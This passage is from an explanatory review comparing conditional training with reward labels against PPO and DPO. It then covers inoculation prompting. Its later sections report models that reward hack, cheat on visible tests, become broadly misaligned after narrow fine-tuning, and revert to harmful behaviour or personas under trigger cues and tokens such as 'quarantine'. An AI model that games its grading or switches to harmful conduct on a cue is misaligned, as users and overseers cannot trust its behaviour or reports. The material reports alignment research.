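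The wording of the feedback mattered little. With only simple good and bad labels, Chain of Hindsight still beat PPO on summaries, by 42.4 percent to 32.1 percent. Its advantage over ordinary labels therefore probably comes from showing the model the two replies together. The advantage also depended on model size, since the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

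The quality of the replies in the dataset mattered too. Liu and colleagues also compared their models with Koala, a model that two of them had helped train to imitate conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Chain of Hindsight, trained on the public preference data, matched Koala, but ordinary conditional training on the same data did much worse. A model can learn from labels which replies are better, but if the best replies in the data are mediocre, it learns to associate the "good" label with mediocre replies.

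*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares three ways of using reward scores on fixed data: filtering, reward-weighted regression and conditioning. It reports that conditioning worked best and performed comparably to PPO while using a simpler training system and much less computing power. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' results in pretraining.

### Scores for several attributes

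A single "good" label can't distinguish an accurate but dull reply from a funny but rude one. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a four-step procedure developed at NVIDIA, therefore scored each reply from 0 to 9 on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.

1. A model learns to predict the scores that people gave to replies in Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations.
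2. This scoring model labels the training data, including another 348,600 conversations that came without such scores.
3. A fresh copy of the base model learns to predict each reply from the prompt and the scores, which appear as text such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9".
4. The new model writes replies to requests for the highest quality. The scoring model labels them with the scores they actually earned, and the language model trains on them.

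Step 4 is the relabelling of upside-down reinforcement learning, done once. The other steps use fixed data.

Dong and colleagues applied this method to an NVIDIA base model with 43 billion weights and tested the result, SteerLM, on 80 questions. GPT-4, as judge, gave SteerLM's replies 4.2 percent more points in total than those of ChatGPT 3.5, an RLHF model. Twelve human raters also tended to prefer SteerLM. Their preferences imply that it would win 59 percent of comparisons, although the two models' confidence intervals overlap. SteerLM's replies averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and the researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour longer replies.

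ChatGPT and SteerLM had different base models and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of labels. The team's tests of its own model are more informative. The model earned 79.7 percent of ChatGPT's score when trained on all the Open Assistant conversations without labels, and 96.2 percent when the human scores were added as labels. Keeping only the 3,400 samples with the highest quality rating did slightly better, at 98.1 percent, so training on the worse replies wasn't necessary for good results. Using predicted scores, which are more consistent than those of many different people, raised the figure to 102.7 percent. The resampling in step 4 added only half a point.

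The scores also let users adjust attributes of the replies, such as humour and toxicity. When asked how to spend a day, the model gave a plain list of activities at low humour settings and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at the highest. On 100 conversation openings chosen to provoke bad replies, the average toxicity score rose from 0.063 at the lowest toxicity setting to 0.104 at the highest, compared with 0.066 for ChatGPT. Dong and colleagues mention game characters as a legitimate use and suggest that developers could limit which attributes the public can set.

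*OpenChat* (2023) reduces the labeling work further by labeling each conversation with the quality of its source, so nobody has to score individual replies. Its main model was Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. It outperformed other open models of that size on three chat benchmarks and reportedly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison with GPT-3.5 has the same weakness as SteerLM's, because the two models differ in much more than the use of labels.

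### Quark and repeated sampling

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) centred their method, *Quark*, on resampling. They aimed to train GPT-2 Large to write less toxic text.

1. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts, and Perspective API scores the results. They go into a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score, divides it into five equal groups and gives each group its own control token.
3. The model trains to predict each continuation from its prompt and token. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original GPT-2.
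4. The model continues the prompts again, this time with the token for the best group. The new text joins the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

Because the groups are relative, the standard for the best token rises as the pool improves. If the model learned every token perfectly, there were no KL penalty, and each round added as many texts as the first, the best token would initially stand for the top fifth of GPT-2's own output. It would stand for the top one in 70 after three more rounds of sampling, and about the top one in 1,400 after ten more. Each round therefore loosens a quantilizer's limit on how much more likely a text can become. Lu and colleagues describe Quark as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

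Fine-tuning with reward labels was compared with PPO, using the same base model and reward. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts, and the toxicity measure was the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The models were also tested on prompts for fiction, which were not part of the training. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

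| Model | Any toxic continuation | Any toxic continuation, fiction prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

Quark also needed fewer weights and less training time, partly because, unlike PPO, it has no separate network for estimating the expected reward. But Perspective API supplied both the reward and the toxicity score used in testing. On the ordinary prompts, human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 percent of pairs and more toxic in 12 percent. They found Quark's text more fluent and more relevant, and less toxic on the fiction prompts. Quark was also slightly better than PPO at changing the sentiment of text.

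Lu and colleagues then changed parts of the loop, which makes it possible to see how much the fresh samples contributed.

| Source of new text | Groups used for training | Any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All five | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Original GPT-2 | All five | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Current model, no tokens | Best only | 14.6% | 14.2 |

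The second row is close to offline conditional training, because all the text comes from the original model. Training on its labels removed most of the toxicity, but the model still produced toxic text for 18.3 percent of prompts, several times as often as PPO did in the main test. The table's figures come from a separate set of validation prompts, so this comparison is inexact. On this task, then, offline labels would have done worse than PPO, while labeling text repeatedly sampled from the improved model roughly matched or beat PPO.

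Training only on the best group (third row) reduced toxicity further, but the writing became much less fluent and varied, probably because the model overfitted to a small set of texts. This is why Lu and colleagues kept the worse groups.

### Relabelling wrong answers

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop for reasoning problems, such as working out dates or tracking objects that people swap. The model is given an instruction and a question, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, the program replaces the instruction with one that a wrong answer would satisfy. The model then trains on its original answer paired with the new instruction.

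The base model was FLAN-T5-Large, and the researchers used 80 percent of each task's questions for training and the rest for testing. The PPO baseline received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another baseline sampled answers and trained the model to imitate only the correct ones. The results below are the published scores averaged over the 12 tasks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
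|---|---|
| None | 26.8% |
| PPO | 34.7% |
| Imitation of the model's own correct answers | 56.2% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 67.7% |
| Imitation of supplied correct answers | 64.1% |

Hindsight relabelling has by far the largest advantage over PPO of any method here, but PPO barely learned. On five of the 12 tasks, PPO did no better than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues searched extensively for better settings and still called its performance unsatisfactory. The gap may show a real advantage of relabelling on small models, since a reward of 0 or 1 gives PPO little to learn from if the model rarely answers correctly. It may also reflect the particular PPO software or settings.

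Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones. Relabelling the wrong answers added about 11 points. The training objective also included a term that pushed the model to give different answers under different instructions, and another that kept its samples varied. Without the term for variety, accuracy on a shape-recognition task fell from 90.3 to 47.2 percent, so labels and ordinary prediction were not enough to produce these results.

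### DPO, the other way to avoid reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in 2023 and also avoids the reinforcement learning loop, but without any labels at use. It starts from RLHF's ideal model, $\pi^*$, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this relationship also works backwards, so one can calculate a text's reward from how much more likely $\pi^*$ makes it than the starting model does. DPO puts that expression into the formula used to train reward models. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it adjusts the language model to maximize

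$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The normalizing constant $Z$ cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. Training therefore makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from the starting model, as in RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. Like conditional training, basic DPO uses fixed data, but it aims for the same optimal model as RLHF.

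### SteerLM, DPO and PPO on the same base model

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared all three approaches under much more equal conditions. The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3 70B and used the same 100,000 conversations for basic fine-tuning. They trained one reward model on about 10,000 pairs of replies, with at least three people rating each reply. The reward model scores replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

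They also introduced SteerLM 2.0, because the original method doesn't check whether the model's replies earn the scores that the prompt requests. For a prompt $x$, requested scores $a$ and a reply $y$, the target is

$$P(y\mid a,x)\propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The method applies Bayes' rule to a label, as ordinary conditional training does, and the reward model provides the probability that a reply earns the requested scores. The language model writes ten replies to each prompt, and the program calculates what share of the total probability each should have. If the model gives a reply 10 percent, training makes that reply more likely when its share should be 30 percent and less likely when it should be 5 percent. The researchers ran two rounds, with fresh samples each time.

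The table shows the results on four tests. MT-Bench has conversations with several requirements and a follow-up question, and GPT-4 Turbo scores the replies out of 10. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. AlpacaEval has mostly simple requests, while over half of the problems in Arena Hard are difficult coding questions.

| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
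|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, then another round on fresh samples | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, after two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

No method won overall. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. SteerLM 2.0 beat PPO on two tests and lost on two, and it had the same record against the two-stage DPO model. Many of the gaps are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on Arena Hard.

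SteerLM's success on MT-Bench calls for some caution because the researchers also used that test to help choose which version of each model to keep. On the other three tests, both SteerLM models scored below the model trained with basic fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM 2.0 suits MT-Bench because learning from ten slightly different replies helps it handle prompts with many requirements.

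SteerLM 2.0 also learned from far more samples than PPO. It used 10 replies to each of 20,000 prompts in each of two rounds, or 400,000 replies. PPO ran for 64 steps with batches of 128, or about 8,000 replies, on a different set of prompts. The researchers did tune PPO, searching over five learning rates and five KL penalties. A longer PPO run might have raised its scores or made the over-optimization worse.

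Fresh samples made little difference to SteerLM, unlike in the Quark experiments. Two rounds of them raised its MT-Bench score by 0.11 points and brought no gains on the other tests. This is probably because the fixed data was already good, since strong language models wrote most of its 100,000 conversations. Quark trained only on GPT-2's own output, so its best examples could improve only as the model did.

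The labels themselves helped more when the fixed training data varied in quality. SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 with the Open Assistant conversations alone, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with the cleaner conversations.

Wang and colleagues requested the maximum score of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but found that 2 worked better than 4 for complexity and verbosity. Earlier work with the original HelpSteer dataset had used 4 for both. The new dataset's replies were about three times as long, so the same score now corresponded to a much longer reply.

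NVIDIA also used SteerLM on its Nemotron models. Wang and colleagues report that the models that supplied replies for the dataset were trained with techniques including SteerLM, basic fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. They sometimes gave SteerLM models random scores to vary the style of the replies, which is harder with a model that has only one style. In the guide to its NeMo training software, NVIDIA describes SteerLM as a different approach to alignment from RLHF, in which labels steer the output and nothing directly reinforces the model's own behaviour.

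### How fair were the comparisons?

The next table gathers the direct results. "Fresh samples" means that the label method trained on new text from the model itself.

| Comparison | Fresh samples | Shared conditions | Judge | Result | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Hindsight and PPO (Liu and colleagues) | No | Base models, data, careful tuning | People | Labels preferred, 45% to 31% on summaries | Yes |
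| One label per reply and PPO (same study) | No | Base models, data, careful tuning | Automatic measures | PPO ahead, narrowly on summaries | Yes, but a crude test |
| Quark and PPO (Lu and colleagues) | Many rounds | Base model, prompts, reward | The reward scorer and people | Toxic text for 3.5% and 4.4% of prompts, people evenly split on toxicity | Mostly |
| Hindsight relabelling and PPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Many rounds | Base model, questions, answer checks | Answer checks | 67.7% and 34.7% correct | Doubtful, as PPO barely learned |
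| SteerLM and ChatGPT 3.5 (Dong and colleagues) | One round | None | GPT-4 and people | Labels slightly ahead | No |
| SteerLM and PPO (Wang and colleagues) | No | Base model, conversations, reward model | Four benchmarks | Two wins each | Mostly |
| SteerLM 2.0 and PPO (same study) | Two rounds | Base model, conversations, reward model | Four benchmarks | Two wins each | Partly, as PPO had far fewer samples |
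| SteerLM 2.0 and two-stage DPO (same study) | Two rounds | Base model, prompts, reward model | Four benchmarks | Two wins each | Mostly |

Chain of Hindsight is the strongest evidence that fixed labelled data can beat PPO, since people judged the output and both methods used the same data. In most of the other fair comparisons, the methods performed nearly equally well. None of these studies convincingly shows that ordinary conditional training, which puts one label in front of each reply, beats PPO.

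All the PPO baselines in the table came from teams that were proposing an alternative to it. PPO was hard to get right, so a company with more experience and computing power might have got more from it than these teams did. In Dong and colleagues' test, an open RLHF model with 30 billion weights reached 94.2 percent of ChatGPT's score, compared with 93.2 percent for its counterpart without RLHF. They took this small gain as support for the view that RLHF is difficult to get working well. The comparisons in the table still suggest that a small team could do about as well with labels as with PPO, and with less trouble.

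### Letting the user choose a trade-off

Ordinary RLHF combines everything that people like about a reply into a single reward, and the developer fixes the balance during training. Reward labels can let the user choose the balance instead. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts several rewards into the prompt, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and trains the model with supervised fine-tuning. More of one usually means less of the other, so a user who requests the maximum of both may be requesting something that no reply can achieve. The method therefore converts the user's preferences into a combination of rewards close to the best available trade-offs. It needed about 10 percent of the GPU time of a multi-objective reinforcement learning baseline.

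Other researchers have added an adjustable input to reinforcement learning itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, want users to decide how strongly a model should avoid rare but very bad replies. The user sets a risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the model tries to maximize the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its replies. Suppose that nine of a model's ten equally likely replies have a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of −5. At $\alpha=1$ the result is the ordinary average, 0.4. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is −0.2, and at $\alpha=0.1$ only the worst reply counts, which gives −5. The training objective averages over risk levels and prompts:

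$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y;\alpha))\big]$$

Here CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average over the worst fraction, $Y$ is the model's reply when given $\alpha$, and $G$ is the reply's reward minus the KL penalty. Each training step draws prompts and risk levels, and the model writes several replies for each. A second network estimates the cutoff below which a reply belongs to the worst fraction. A policy-gradient update then changes both networks.

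A "good" label describes an existing reply, while the risk level sets what the model should optimize. This method therefore offers a choice of trade-off but still maximizes reward.

The researchers tested the method on models from 70 million to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A single model with an adjustable risk level nearly matched separate models trained for particular levels. Writing the risk level in the prompt gave less reliable control than using it to change some of the model's weights directly. The researchers therefore used a small network that takes the risk level, $\alpha$, as input and mixes several sets of weight adjustments. Methods like SteerLM, which depend on numbers in the prompt, may have the same problem, though a number for risk may be harder for a model to interpret than one for humour.

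Researchers also continue to study control over attributes outside reinforcement learning. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on conditional pretraining, uses SteerLM-style fine-tuning as a baseline, placing a list of attributes and their levels before each of 361,018 training conversations.

### Conditioning on written feedback

A numeric reward label leaves out the reasons for the score. Some newer methods condition on a written critique instead, much as Chain of Hindsight uses verbal labels. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote the feedback for a dialogue task, and the resulting model stayed about as close to its starting point as a DPO model did. The same paper's reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting point and had very high perplexity, so supervised training on labels does not by itself prevent drift.

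*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) starts with fixed data and then moves to fresh samples, as SteerLM 2.0 does. It assumes that language models already understand feedback and can combine comments in ways the training data never did, just as image generators combine familiar captions into new scenes. A request could then describe a better reply than any in the dataset. However, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that learns to follow written critiques may also follow wrong ones.

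The comparisons in the table used PPO and DPO, but many developers have since adopted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It therefore doesn't need PPO's separate network for estimating rewards. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) combines GRPO with conditioning. The model writes a group of replies, receives written feedback and writes improved versions with the feedback in the prompt. GRPO then trains the model both to write better replies without feedback and to make better use of feedback when it is provided. The trained model doesn't need feedback in the prompt, so the conditioning mainly supplies better samples for reinforcement learning.

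## Does labelling bad training text keep it out of ordinary behaviour?

Conditional training teaches a model to write bad text and relies on the label to keep that text out of its normal output. The simplest way to find out what bad text the model can write is to prompt it with the "bad" label. Korbak and his co-authors tried this, and Korbak reported in an online discussion of their 2023 paper that the models tended to write toxic text after the "bad" token.

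### A switch to bad behaviour

He added that the "bad" label covered about 95 percent of sentences in the toxicity experiment, so many sentences with that label were not actually bad. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on such a broad label can make a sentence at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as it would be without the label. An ideal model in its "bad" mode would therefore be hardly worse than a model with ordinary pretraining. If the label were kept for the worst 1 percent of sentences, it could make a sentence up to 100 times as likely.

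Some readers worried that anyone who could insert the single token that marks bad text could make a released model concentrate on what the developer wanted to suppress. How much this matters depends on how capable the model is in that mode, which Korbak said the team had not studied systematically. The model might also produce the token itself halfway through a reply, since it learned to predict the labels along with the text, but a developer can easily block that.

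One proposed remedy was to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the weights just before release. A user would then have to rediscover the numbers that represented the token inside the network. A developer could also block the token's direction in the network's internal activations. Another proposal was to spoil the bad mode by replacing, say, half of the text labelled "bad" with random noise. Nobody in the discussion reported testing these ideas.

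Noise would probably damage the "good" mode too, because the model also learns facts and language from the bad text. Deleting the token should do very little damage, but the network could still write the bad text, and something else in a prompt might trigger it. In the earlier attacks on these models, lists of invented email addresses led them to output personal data even after the "good" label.

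### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, described a technique that makes use of the bad mode (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards.

1. **Describe the flaw.** The developer has training data that teach something useful together with something unwanted, such as Python programming together with cheating on tests. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted part.
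2. **Add the instruction to the training prompts.** The answers stay as they are, cheating included.
3. **Fine-tune as usual.** The model learns to give those answers to those prompts.
4. **Leave the instruction out at use.** Users get the model without it.

As Wichers and colleagues point out, methods based on control tokens need labels that separate good outputs from bad ones. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the problem, because the same kind of instruction can go in front of every example.

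It may seem strange to prevent a behaviour by asking for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. If the model already cheats when someone asks it to, the cheating answers give training little reason to make it cheat in general. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as a formula:

$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{request}})$$

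Here $T$ is the strength of a trait, such as flattery. $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are its strength under an ordinary prompt before and after training, $T_{\text{data}}$ is its strength in the training answers, and $T_{\text{request}}$ is its strength when someone asks the untrained model for it. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery normally and 80 when asked to flatter, and the training answers score 90. With $k=1$, training on those answers with the request included raises the normal score by 10 points, to 20. Training on them without the request raises it to 90. In a small test on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits, $k$ was usually close to 1.

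A careless request during training can also keep a model from learning good traits. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on replies that were both empathetic and playful while requesting playfulness. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn much empathy either, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic. When they trained on brief, playful replies and requested brevity, the model learned to be playful and stayed about as wordy as before.

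### The first experiments

Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless case by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

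They then tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment with three training sets. However, the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent after training. The instruction described malice but not insecure code, and it seems to have affected only what it described.

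The request also has to mean something to the model already. Putting a meaningless string of characters in front of every example did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a sentence about programming that did not mention the errors. A control token can start without a meaning because conditional training puts one token before good text and another before bad text, and the model learns what each token means from the contrast. If every example has the same token, there is no contrast to learn from.

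Tan and colleagues first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, what the labels meant by training it to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". After that, labelling training text with "You are Bob" kept Spanish out of the model's ordinary behaviour about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" worked less well at keeping out capitals.

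Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data.

| Model | Useful lesson | Unwanted lesson | Effect of requesting the unwanted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Python programming | Writing code that passes only the visible test | More correct programs, less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
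| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with whatever the user says | Less false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | Four of five requests reduced it |

The programming result is the most striking, because the model was trained only on examples of cheating. With two of the four requests, it still wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples without learning to cheat.

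Requests that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". A model with safety training may also refuse the request, which then provides little inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for bad advice often failed, possibly for this reason, and that asking the model to play a villainous adviser drew out more misalignment.

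The worry that a label could become a switch for bad behaviour was justified for two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, which became more willing to misbehave when asked. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to programming.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on using the technique in reinforcement learning. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues summarise that study and compare it with their own experiments.

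The Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how their tasks were graded. The misbehaviour spread to chat questions and to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a longer task with tools. RLHF safety training then removed it from the chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some agentic tests. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train its production Claude models.

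Conditioning supplements reinforcement learning here rather than replacing it. The model still writes its own attempts and gets a reward when a hack succeeds, but the changed prompt affects what it learns from that reward about how to behave elsewhere.

The Anthropic researchers also tried a version closer to conditional training, which did worse. They took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was acceptable, and used the result for supervised fine-tuning. This did not prevent the wider misalignment, especially on agentic tests. In the successful version, the permission was already in the prompt when the model wrote the episodes.

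*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is an independent replication in a simple, open-source environment, with four or five reinforcement learning runs per condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduced it, as did training in environments the model could not easily hack. The researchers also tried replacing the prompt with a belief they planted beforehand through synthetic documents. The model behaved as if it had acquired the belief, but this gave no protection against misalignment.

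### Cues that bring the behaviour back

The Anthropic study tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90 percent reduction describes behaviour without that cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt resembles the training context. They used supervised fine-tuning, asked the models open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and counted misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models trained to give harmful advice. The misbehaviour was usually rare until the right cue appeared.

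| Study | Training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o on recipes, with poison in the 20% that were fish dishes | A question about a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B on harmful advice, with inoculation | The inoculation prompt | 1.2% | 48.1% |

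The training data in the first two rows had no added labels. In the first row, the recipes were dangerous only when they contained fish, so fish came to work as a control token. In the second row, the format of code did the same. A developer who labels data is therefore adding one more cue to the many it already contains.

Conditional training has an advantage over inoculation prompting here, provided the data are varied enough. A forum full of insults also contains polite sentences, which get the "good" label, so the model is trained on good behaviour in a bad setting. With inoculation prompting, every flawed example comes with a request for the flaw, and often no example shows how to behave in the same setting without that request, so the data don't determine where the flawed behaviour should stop. The "good" label failed against email lists because of a similar gap in the data.

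Unexpected prompts can bring out misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" did so in a model trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt. Dubiński and colleagues later found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" did too, although it had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. When they trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", this almost disappeared in nine of ten runs. Restoring the prompt at test time brought the persona back in nearly 100 percent of replies, far more often than without inoculation. The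 prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought it back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs stayed at zero and others reached 90 percent. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to it. It's therefore hard to say which result is typical.

To predict which prompts would act as triggers, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. For the 7-billion-weight model, the similarity between these states had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the prompts. For a 14-billion-weight model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. A filter that blocks prompts resembling the inoculation prompt would therefore miss some triggers. The evidence is only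 correlational and covers one family of models.

Training conditions closer to Anthropic's weakened the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When another model had written the answers, restoring the prompt at test time produced misaligned replies to 21.6 percent of unrelated questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6 percent, and similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training on self-written answers also lowered the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind the answers lowered it too, from 18.4 to 3.1 percent in DeepSeek-V3.1, although some of that drop came from a change in format.

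These differences may partly explain why inoculation did so well in the Anthropic study. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much cue-dependent misbehaviour remains in a production model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and tries to remove its effect by further training. The researchers restore the prompt and train the model to reply as it would without the prompt.

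### A special token for bad behaviour

The proposal to delete the "bad" token assumes that the bad behaviour depends on the token. O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including Korbak, who was by then at OpenAI, came close to testing this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion weights, hoping that ordinary prompts would not evoke a token with no earlier meaning. A developer could also stop the model from writing the token.

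1. The model trained on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well everywhere else. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. It learned to hold conversations from 200,000 examples that did not mention the token.
3. It trained on about 18,000 conversations with risky medical, financial or sports advice. The system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation, said that the model was in quarantine mode and included the token.
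4. The researchers tested it without the token.

The token confined part of the bad behaviour. Without it, the model gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases, against 49 percent for a comparison model that had not seen the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the model averaged 17 percent and the comparison model 41 percent. The researchers then changed a few words of the system prompt, still without using the token.

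| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" brought back about as much risky advice as the comparison model gave. All four prompts had produced almost no misbehaviour before the training on risky advice, so the words alone were not enough to cause it. Deleting the token from this model would not have stopped people from triggering the bad behaviour with a related word. Conditional training from the start of pretraining might link the behaviour more closely to its token, but nobody has published a test of this.

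The method was also hard to get right. More documents helped only up to about 300 million tokens, and at 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice had risen again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the model may learn the bad behaviour in the documents more readily than the condition attached to it. The same settings did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights, and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Plain inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and did about equally well on the broader tests.

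The token worked best in the reinforcement learning experiments. When the researchers rewarded only dangerous advice, the models trained on text about the widest range of misbehaviour gave almost no misaligned answers without the token in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. In a second experiment, the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, such as avoiding exclamation marks. The token-trained models gave more misaligned answers when a test question included similar instructions, whereas models trained with plain inoculation prompting hardly changed.

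## Does conditional training leave the model a predictor, and would that be safer?

The evidence so far concerns what labelled models write, but the safety case for conditional training also depends on what kind of system it produces. In 2023, Korbak, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had worked together on the pretraining experiments, gave five reasons to expect fewer serious failures from it in more capable models:

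1. The model does not learn to maximize reward, so it should exploit the scoring function's errors less.
2. Its behaviour still makes sense as a prediction of web text, which makes it easier to reason about.
3. Human text anchors it, and people's writing makes catastrophic outcomes very unlikely.
4. Its own outputs cannot influence its training data.
5. Its objective is simple and short-sighted, which may make long-term goals less likely to form.

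They described these as hypotheses. Their experiments gave little evidence about most of them, because the models had 124 million weights and were probably too small to form long-term plans or deceive anyone.

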